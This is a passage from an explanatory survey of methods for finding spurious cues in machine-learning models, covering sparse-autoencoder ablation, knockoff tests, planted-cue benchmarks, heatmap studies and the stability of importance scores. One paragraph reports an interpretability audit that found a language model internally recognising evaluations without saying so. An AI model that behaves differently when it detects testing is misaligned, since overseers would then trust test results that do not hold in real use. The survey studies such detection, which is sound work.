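| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

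Switching off the units nearly removed the classifier's dependence on gender and improved its accuracy on profession. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give that the original classifier relied on gender, even though its activations contained enough information about the job. Switching off neurons worked much less well, despite the unfair advantage that the researchers picked them using balanced data that SHIFT never saw. The researchers had also tried to judge neurons by interpreting them, but gave up because almost none made sense.

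SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the cue in advance, but Marks and colleagues did, because they had built the dataset around it. This is an important weakness, because someone who wasn't expecting gender might judge the relevance of the 67 units differently. Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards, and the autoencoders failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance in its activations, so a cue in that remainder would have no unit to switch off.

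Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a dataset can leave it unclear what a unit represents. If all the doctors in a dataset are men and all the men are doctors, a unit that responds to every one of them could represent "doctor" or "man". Marks and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by reading the passages of general text that each unit responded to, since gender and profession don't always coincide there. But a unit may also behave differently in different kinds of text. Lee and colleagues cite a unit that was interpreted as representing refusal of requests in chat-formatted data, an interpretation that didn't hold in ordinary web text.

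### Turning the repair into a score

SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a version of SHIFT to measure how well an autoencoder separates a cue from the task. The score for *spurious correlation removal* is the share of the lost accuracy that switching off units restores:

score = (accuracy with units off − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

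For the biographies, this gives a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. A score of 0 means no improvement. A low score can mean that the autoencoder spreads the cue over many units, or that the units for gender also carry information about profession, so removing them damages both kinds of information.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, used the score to test a change in how autoencoders learn. Each unit has one list of weights for detecting its concept and another for writing it back into the activations, and the two can diverge. Aligned training forces their inner product to equal 1. On Pythia-160M, this raised the removal score however many units were active at once. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the standard method was slightly better when about 110 units or fewer were active. Above that, aligned training was better, and its advantage grew as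 more units were active. The Gemma results point against Brzozowski and Chung's suggestion that alignment helps more when the autoencoder is limited to fewer active units.

An autoencoder that reproduces activations more accurately isn't necessarily better at removing a cue. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEBench compared more than 200 autoencoders and found no consistent link between the two. A concept can also be spread across many units. In *AudioSAE*'s experiments on speech models, erasing a concept required removing between 19% and 27% of the units, too many for a person to check one by one.

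### A cue nobody had planted

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic were testing whether sparse autoencoder units are a better basis for classifiers than raw activations when they found a shortcut they had not planted. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), they trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Because its inputs were autoencoder units, the researchers could see which units had the largest weights and read the prompts that activated them.

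One unit that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as requests for 2,000 words with headers in italics. Such instructions have nothing to do with whether a prompt is dangerous. The training prompts were synthetic. In three of the synthetic datasets, the unit was active in 10–15% of prompts, and a strong majority of its activity came from harmless ones. The cue was a training artifact, created by how the prompts had been written.

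The researchers then removed the unit and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on several synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people, as expected for a spurious cue that helps only where the artifact is present. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. Still, this case is better evidence of discovery than the biographies, because the researchers had not planted the cue.

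### Chance correlations among thousands of units

UNMASK had to correct for chance correlations when testing 172 rules, and the problem is bigger with thousands of units. If none of an autoencoder's 32,768 units were related to the label, about 1,600 would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with *knockoffs*. A computer creates a fake copy of every unit. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, but it makes them without looking at the labels. A single classifier then learns from originals and copies together. If β is the weight it gives an original and β′ the weight it gives the copy, the statistic for that unit is

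W = |β| − |β′|

For a unit with no real relation to the label, the original and its copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. For a threshold t,

estimated share of false findings = (1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / number of units with W ≥ t

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 most active units and set the limit on false findings at 10%. The method selected 129 units. At that limit, at most 11 units can have had a W as far below zero as the selected ones were above it.

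Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters of the units are noise or spurious correlations, but the method limits only false findings, so a unit that fails the test may still be informative. That limit also depends on good copies of the units. He made the copies with a bell-curve approximation, which fits badly when a unit is zero for most inputs. He also reports only one run on one model.

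A larger problem for finding shortcuts is that spurious cues can pass the knockoff test. The test removes coincidences, but a spurious cue is really correlated with the label in the data, even if that correlation may not last. Given enough examples, the academic-formatting unit should pass because harmless prompts contained more of that formatting, and so should a unit for the hospital tag. Knockoffs also don't test whether the language model uses the unit. Testing that still requires switching the unit off or editing the input.

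Those experiments also need controls. If researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the output may change only because the reconstruction is imperfect. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the reconstruction error ε back, so that only the chosen unit changes, and comparing the effect with that of same-sized edits elsewhere. They also cite work in which autoencoders trained on a randomised language model scored about as well on some measures of interpretability as those trained on a real one. A plausible explanation may therefore reflect little of what the network has learned, as with the heatmaps that survived scrambled weights.

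### When a simple probe is enough

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and for a cue that researchers can already name, a probe on the original activations often works as well. A survey by Aparin and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which autoencoder units had no advantage over linear probes on several classification tasks. According to the survey, some earlier results in favour of autoencoders came from comparisons with weak probes that used only the last token's activations. When a probe could combine information from the whole text, the apparent advantage shrank.

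Bricken and colleagues got mixed results on harmful prompts. The classifier built on autoencoder units had an AUC of 0.96 on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, against 0.90 for the one built on raw activations. The raw-activation classifier did slightly better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues consider it a strong baseline, but it would not have revealed the academic formatting so readily, because its weights apply to numbers nobody can interpret.

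Lamsiyah and colleagues made a similar distinction in October 2026. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe if the target is known, and using an autoencoder when a reusable list of concepts would help to discover something new. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, disputes that networks need untangling at all. In a recent essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he offers the working hypothesis that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are, and that older architectures and weak tools made neurons look muddled. By contrast, Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons they examined in Pythia-70M.

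Large AI companies have become less interested in complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes written reasoning a poorer place to look for cues.

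In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary language. They train one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct it from the description. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model internally classified the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. If a model's behaviour depends on that classification, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

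## Whether the tests find cues nobody told them about

Someone checking a finished model usually doesn't know which cues to suspect, but most of the tests described so far worked because the researchers already suspected the cue or had built it in. To find out how well a test would work without such knowledge, researchers run it on models whose faults they know and compare the results with those faults.

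A *planted cue* is a spurious cue that experimenters add to training data to check whether a test can find it. They might paste a tag onto every image of one class, train a model on those images, and confirm that adding the tag to new images changes the model's predictions. They also train a clean model on data without the cue. A good test detects the cue in the first model and does not report it in the second. The clean model is needed because a method that highlighted every tag, whether or not the model used it, would otherwise look perfect.

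### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added cues to film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented words at random places in the copies and set the labels to match, which made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single invented word determined the label. In the second, that word determined the label only if another invented word was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two invented words.

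They trained two kinds of network, BERT and an older type called an LSTM. Networks trained with the cue correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing it, while networks trained on the original data got 50% right. Nothing else in those texts predicted the label, so the networks trained with the cue must have used the inserted words. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the cue in long film reviews, counting one top word for the single-word cue and two for the others.

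| Method | Network | One word | Word in context | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On the LSTM, all three methods found the single word every time, but they did much worse when the cue had two parts. The best method also depended on the network. Gradient size was the most accurate for BERT but found only about half of each two-word cue in the LSTM.

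The results also depended on the method for reducing a word's gradient to a single number. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Treating that list as a vector and taking its length gave the 0.99 in the table, while averaging its entries gave about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which averaged, had found planted words only 12–13% of the time. The Bastings results come from a single training run.

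### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Every text in that test contained the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also asked what an auditor would see without knowing which examples to look at. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added one cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class, which for the hand X-rays was "pre-puberty".

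They confirmed reliance with a *spurious score*. They took images without the cue that the model had placed in some other class, added the cue, and computed

spurious score = images that move to the cue's class / all such images

If adding the tag to 200 of these X-rays changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.90. A model counted as reliant if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

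The researchers then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the measure of image similarity that Binder and colleagues had criticised in another context. They made three comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the reliant model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the reliant model's heatmap for an image without the cue, compared with the clean model's. A high value is bad, because an auditor would see nothing unusual.
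- **False alarm:** the clean model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with the reliant model's. A high value is bad, because the clean model would look faulty.

The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
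| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the heatmaps showed the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, but not the blur.

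The heatmaps also tended to show the tag when the model ignored it. On similarity to the ideal heatmap of the tag, the clean model's heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 of the model that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance until someone tests the model with the tag edited. Guided backpropagation had the best score for the known tag and the worst for false alarms, which fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps barely depend on what the network has learned.

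The results for the unknown tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not reveal it, but three of the four had values below 0.4, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Two clean models might differ just as much, but the table doesn't include that comparison. Even if the difference is real, an auditor couldn't tell from it which model was faulty or why.

Other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV, which uses concept vectors, detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them. It missed the blur and raised no false alarms. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they couldn't distinguish the reliant models from the clean ones. They also ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, a reliant model's ranking contained more tagged images,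 but an auditor would have to start with a tagged X-ray to see this.

The ACE method cuts images into segments and tests those segments as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts first. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images examined and was ineffective for the stripe and blur.

### A trial with 200 people

In the same study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

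| Shown with the predictions | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered participants' median willingness to recommend the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the model.

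The warning may have made people who saw TCAV scores more suspicious in general. They rated the clean model one point lower as well, so the gap between the two models was one point with or without a warning. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. Among warned participants who saw only predictions, the faulty model got a higher rating than the clean one.

These results look much worse than those of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose explanations led nearly all the students to mention the snow behind the wolves. But those students had also seen two misclassified pictures that pointed to the cue.

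### Information that people don't notice

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain any information about an unknown cue, even if people can't see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models to classify computer-generated shapes. The planted cue was a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. They then trained a second network to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty model, using explanations from 70 models of each kind. The divergence score is this network's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, where guessing would score 50%.

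On one dataset, integrated gradients heatmaps revealed the faulty models almost every time, with scores of 100% for the square, 99.6% for the stripe and 98.7% for the noise. The scores were at least 98.4% even for images that had no cue and came from classes unrelated to it, although a person would see no obvious fault in those heatmaps. On a second dataset, the scores were lower, at 72% to 83% overall and 59% to 69% for images with no connection to the cue.

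Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures used in the earlier study. In their test, random heatmaps scored 0.996 on the unknown-cue comparison and ideal ones scored 0.991, so the measure couldn't separate useful explanations from noise. However, Adebayo and colleagues report that random images have almost no similarity under SSIM. The two teams may have scaled their heatmaps differently, which would make their numbers hard to compare.

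Both studies can be right about their main findings, since a heatmap may contain a pattern that a trained network can detect and a person can't. The network also had the advantage of learning from 70 models with the same planted cue as the models it was tested on, while an ordinary auditor has a single model with an unknown fault. To match the auditor's situation more closely, researchers could train the network on models that rely on stripes and squares, then test whether it recognises a model that relies on noise.

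### Letting software propose the cue

Newer methods are meant to describe the cue in words. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK searches the training data for candidate cues, then tests the model.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) starts from the model's behaviour instead. Its software silences different parts of a recording in 100-millisecond steps to find which parts affect the prediction, then keeps roughly the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe these fragments. For each of the six, a language model looks for recurring concepts in the descriptions of 30 clips per class. The software reports a concept if it recurs in the descriptions from at least three of the six models.

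The researchers chose real recordings in which two sounds occur together, such as applause and laughter. They trained one classifier on clips with the extra sound and another on clips without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly better on test clips that contained the extra sound. They measured performance by recall, defined here as the average of the accuracy on the target class and the accuracy on everything else.

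| Target and planted cue | Recall with the cue | Recall without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

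The software clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", but someone could listen to the fragments to find out what that meant. It correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned to use it.

It also reported none of the planted cues for the clean classifiers. But for the clean applause classifier, it listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" alongside applause. The researchers attribute "explosion" to a misidentified burst of clapping and "beep" to music that the editing had cut short. Crowd noise was common in those clips, so it may be an unplanned shortcut. An auditor who didn't know the classifier was clean would have to investigate all three.

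The vote that removes such errors can also remove correct answers. One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified all four shortcuts on its own, including wind, but nobody could have known in advance to trust that model over the others.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for associations in models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. Their software captions a set of images, extracts the things mentioned, and computes for each one

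Δ = share of top-ranked images that mention it − share of all images that mention it

One model ranked smiling faces higher than others when a set of faces was searched for "person", with a Δ of 12.3 percentage points for "smiling". Of 15 such associations that could be checked on a second set of faces, 14 had the same direction.

The researchers work out how captioning mistakes affect Δ. If the captioner mentions smiles in a fraction α of the images that have them and β of those that don't, the expected value of Δ is (α − β) times the true difference. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14. The expected direction is right whenever α is greater than β. This assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rates in the top-ranked images as in the rest, which may be false if it has learned the same associations as the model under test.

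The software found image features that predicted which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUC of 0.93. This association doesn't show that the model relies on those features, because smiling faces, for example, may rank higher for another reason, such as better lighting. In a check on Waterbirds, water and trees often appeared in the captions, but this adds little evidence because they would have appeared whichever features the model used.

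### Tools that need a labelled suspect

Two other recent tools can sometimes help after a search, but they can't replace it. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start with a labelled attribute, such as a patient's sex, and find where in the image it affects the model. They compare heatmaps from three models: the one under test, one trained to predict the attribute, and a reference trained on balanced data. They subtract what the reference heatmap predicts from the other two, then measure how well those two still agree in each region. Finally, they group images with similar patterns.

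In one experiment, 90% of the training X-rays with fluid around the lungs came from women and 90% of those without it came from men, so a model could use sex as a shortcut. The regions linked to the shortcut were mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs. For one type of network, weakening the model's activations there and strengthening those linked to the task narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points. Weakening randomly shuffled regions did not change the gap on average.

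The method worked less well on tissue images from different hospitals, where it reduced a 31.6-point gap by only 3.1 points. Staining and scanner differences affect the whole image, so there is no separate region to weaken. Achara and colleagues suggest first using other methods to propose attributes. The method also needs a less biased reference model, and an auditor may not have enough balanced data to train one.

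In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combine many detectors that look for a labelled attribute in a model's activations. They tested 12 of them on artificial activations, using a few of the numbers to plant a difference between two groups. Three detectors raised an alarm every time, even when there was no difference. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms and still caught differences of 0.5 standard deviations or more, but missed the weakest planted difference, 0.2.

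Only five of the twelve detectors could change the result of the vote in this test. Four never responded and three always did, so the outcome depended on whether at least four of the remaining five agreed.

On chest X-rays, between five and eight of 13 detectors found the patient's sex, age or race in the activations. Three of the 13 always raise an alarm, and excluding them leaves two to five of ten. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that finding these attributes doesn't show that a model relies on them, for the same reason that a successful probe doesn't.

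### From planted cues to natural ones

The planted cues in these experiments are often stronger than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues required their faulty models to change their answer more than 85% of the time when the cue appeared. By contrast, when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side marker on a positive X-ray, the COVID-19 diagnosis stayed the same. A method that finds strong planted cues could easily miss weaker natural ones.

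A cue's strength affects how easy it is to find, but so does having an obvious name when the method reports cues in words. In the audio experiment, laughter had the smallest effect of the four learned shortcuts, yet five of the six audio-language models named it. Wind had the second-largest effect but was described only vaguely. Scanner differences often have no obvious name, which makes them harder for such a method to report.

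Planted cues also tend to be simpler than natural ones, so good results on them can be misleading. In the text experiment, perfect results on a single word didn't carry over to two words in the same reviews. Natural shortcuts may involve several cues, like the source tag and the hurdles for the horse classifier, so removing one may not reveal everything a model relies on.

The results of Cajas and colleagues suggest that tests with planted cues can even rank methods in the wrong order. Two detectors that compare groups statistically and geometrically caught the weakest planted difference but found nothing in the main chest X-ray tests. A clustering detector missed that planted difference but raised an alarm for every attribute and network in the X-ray tests, possibly because the planted difference affected only a few of the numbers, whereas sex or race may affect many of them slightly. However,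 nobody knows the right answer for the X-rays, so some of the clustering detector's alarms may be false.

Failure on a planted cue is therefore usually more informative than success, but neither settles how well a method will find natural cues. Discoveries in ordinary data, such as the padding on the aeroplane pictures and the academic formatting in harmless prompts, show that a search can find a cue nobody planted, but not how often it misses one, because nobody has a full list of the cues in those models. Bolaños and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They selected real recordings in which two sounds occur together, so the cue is natural but the researchers still know what the software should find. Their experiment covers only five pairs of sounds, each with one intended cue.

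## Whether importance scores survive retraining

The searches described so far usually examine one finished model. But developers often retrain a model, or train several and keep one, and a feature that ranks first in one model may rank tenth in the next. *Importance stability* is how consistent importance scores remain when someone retrains the model, resamples the data or changes the attribution method.

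An importance score can stay the same across retrained models even if the feature is not stable, meaning that its relation to the correct answer changes in other settings. If a hospital tag predicts illness better than anything else in the training data, it may rank first in every retrained model, and all of those models will fail at a hospital with different tags. Scores can also change when the features are stable. Suppose pneumonia produces two signs on the lungs that nearly always appear together. One model may rely on one sign and the next model on the other, so the scores change although both models diagnose well.

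### Four combinations

| | Score stays the same when the model is retrained | Score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | Every model uses the same lung sign. One ranking describes them all. | Models switch between two lung signs. No single ranking fits them all, but their predictions can still be sound. |
| Spurious cue | Every model uses the hospital tag. Retraining on the same data won't help. | Some models use the tag and others don't. Editing the tag can identify the ones that don't. |

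Retraining can show whether a model's reliance on a feature is an artifact of one training run. If the same feature ranks at the top in 20 retrained models, a developer can conclude that the next model will probably use it too. Determining whether the feature is stable or spurious requires other evidence, such as images from another hospital or knowledge of how the tags get onto the images.

Unstable importance scores are sometimes useful. If half of the retrained models don't use the tag and are just as accurate as the rest, the tag isn't necessary for that accuracy, and the developer can choose a model that doesn't use it.

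### Why equally accurate models differ

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why models fail outside their training data. In a structural failure, the spurious cue improves accuracy on data like the training data, as the invented hospital tag does. *Underspecification* means that the same training procedure could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

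One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, and one can estimate only this difference from the case counts. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%.

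D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image networks by training 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with its accuracy on corrupted ones.

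Another experiment measured reliance on a particular cue. The researchers pretrained BERT five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they computed a gap such as

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

and correlated these gaps with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The 100 models were about equally good at the task, as their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The correlation with women's employment, however, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer could therefore reduce the reliance on gender by choosing among these models. Choosing would not eliminate it, because even the lowest correlation was well above zero.

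Unstable scores can also matter when the competing features are closely correlated, as with the two lung signs. D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which are nearly always inherited together. They built 1,000 models, each using a different selection of one variant from every correlated group. The models were similarly accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied much more for other participants. A model's accuracy for British participants barely predicted its accuracy for the others (rank correlation 0.135), so the variants were interchangeable only for the British group. Likewise, a model that relies on the wrong lung sign may fail in children if the two signs occur separately in them.

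### The range of importance over all good models

One response to this variety is to describe all the good models instead of one. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one:

R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

The name "Rashomon set" comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, used these sets to find the highest and lowest importance a feature can have. They measured each model's error relative to that of a reference model fixed in advance, which need not be the best one.

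Their measure of importance is a version of permutation importance that uses a ratio instead of a difference:

MR = error after shuffling the feature / error before shuffling

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means that shuffling the feature does not change the model's error, and an MR of 2 means that shuffling doubles it. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set.

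Suppose the tag rule and the lung rule are the only possible models for the 1,000 invented X-rays. Shuffling the tags raises the tag rule's error from 10% to about 50%, so its MR for the tag is 5. The lung rule has an error of 15% and an MR of 1 for the tag. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, both rules are in the Rashomon set and the tag's MR ranges from 1 to 5, so a good model may rely on the tag completely or not at all. If the tolerance is 2 points, only the tag rule remains and the range shrinks to 5, which means that any model that accurate must rely on the tag.

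If the lower end of the range is above 1, every good model relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, none relies on it much. The range depends on the tolerance and the kind of model considered, so a report of the range should include both.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the tool, but they had its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They considered a flexible family of models that predict these scores, and kept those whose error was at most about 10% above the reference model's. Model class reliance was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and 1.77 to 3.61 for age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. All the models they kept therefore depended on age, prior offences and charge type as a group, while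 shuffling race and sex raised each model's error by at most 56%.

These ranges apply to COMPAS only if the family contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, and nobody outside the company could check this. A low value for race also doesn't rule out indirect effects. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where police arrest some groups more often than others.

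Correlated features tend to have wide ranges because a good model can use either one. For these features, the researchers propose shuffling a feature only among examples that have the same values for the other features. This measures how much a model needs the information that only that feature provides. For the two lung signs, the ordinary range would be wide and the conditional range would be close to 1, since either sign could replace the other.

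The exact range is hard to compute for complex models. Fisher and colleagues give methods for linear and kernel-based models but describe neural networks as an open problem. Researchers who study neural networks usually train many and compare the ones that perform well, but this can miss good models that their training procedure rarely produces.

### Comparing the top of two rankings

To compare two models' scores, researchers often count how many features appear near the top of both rankings. If A and B are the sets of the k highest-scoring features in the two models, the *top-k overlap* is

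overlap = number of features in both A and B / k

Suppose one model's four most important features are the tag, a shadow, fluid and heart size, and another's are the tag, fluid, rib contrast and the shadow. Three of the four appear in both lists, so the top-4 overlap is 0.75. Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Here the index is 3/5, or 0.6.

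The measure ignores order within the top k, so the top-4 overlap does not change if two lung signs swap first and second place. It falls if they swap fourth and fifth place, even if their scores hardly differ. Some overlap also occurs by chance. Two random lists of k out of d features overlap by k/d on average, or 0.2 for four out of 20 features.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used top-k overlap to find out which kinds of randomness change the scores. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout (which switches off random units during training), either one at a time or all together. For each of these four conditions, they trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular datasets and two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept the networks whose accuracy was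 within a given tolerance of the best in the pool, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

They then computed attributions with gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures the change in output. They compared the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features only between networks that gave the same answer on the input, so low overlap can't result from different predictions.

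On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced less overlap between rankings than changing the order of the examples or the dropout, for all four attribution methods. These differences were smaller on the images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely on images because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two random top-10% lists have an expected overlap of 10% for any number of features, so the number of values doesn't explain a higher average overlap.

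Having more good models did not necessarily reduce agreement. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights made accuracy vary more, so it usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, yet those networks disagreed the most. The other two sources left more networks, which agreed better in both predictions and attributions. On the images, widening the tolerance added many networks but barely changed the overlap.

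The networks also differed in their individual predictions. On CIFAR-10, up to about half of the test images received different predictions from at least two networks in the set, while on Fashion-MNIST the figure was typically below 20%. Adding networks to a set can't lower this figure, so the high disagreement in the small sets is more notable. The tabular and image experiments used different architectures, so they don't show whether the type of data or the type of network explains the contrast in their results.

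### A gene that depends on a setting

In genetics, researchers often publish the ranking itself as their result, because it determines which genes they study next. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Each model had a penalty that discourages large weights, and Bensmail tried 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 divisions of the patients into training and test sets. Such a model has only one best set of weights for a given dataset and penalty, so models trained on the same division differed only because of the penalty.

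Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly penalised models were only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly penalised ones, but their gene rankings differed. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised ones. The gene CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for the strongly penalised models and in 87 for the weakly penalised ones. The two ends of the penalty range still shared about 34 of their top 50 genes.

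The difference in accuracy was small, but the strongly penalised models did better in 96 of the 100 divisions. Bensmail also examined the genes most characteristic of each kind of model at 30 sites that had supplied tissue. Of the 12 genes for the strongly penalised models, 10 separated tumours from normal tissue in the same direction at most sites, compared with 5 of the 12 for the weakly penalised models. Unlike the rankings alone, this comparison gives some evidence about which features are stable, but the evidence is limited because all the sites belong to the same collection.

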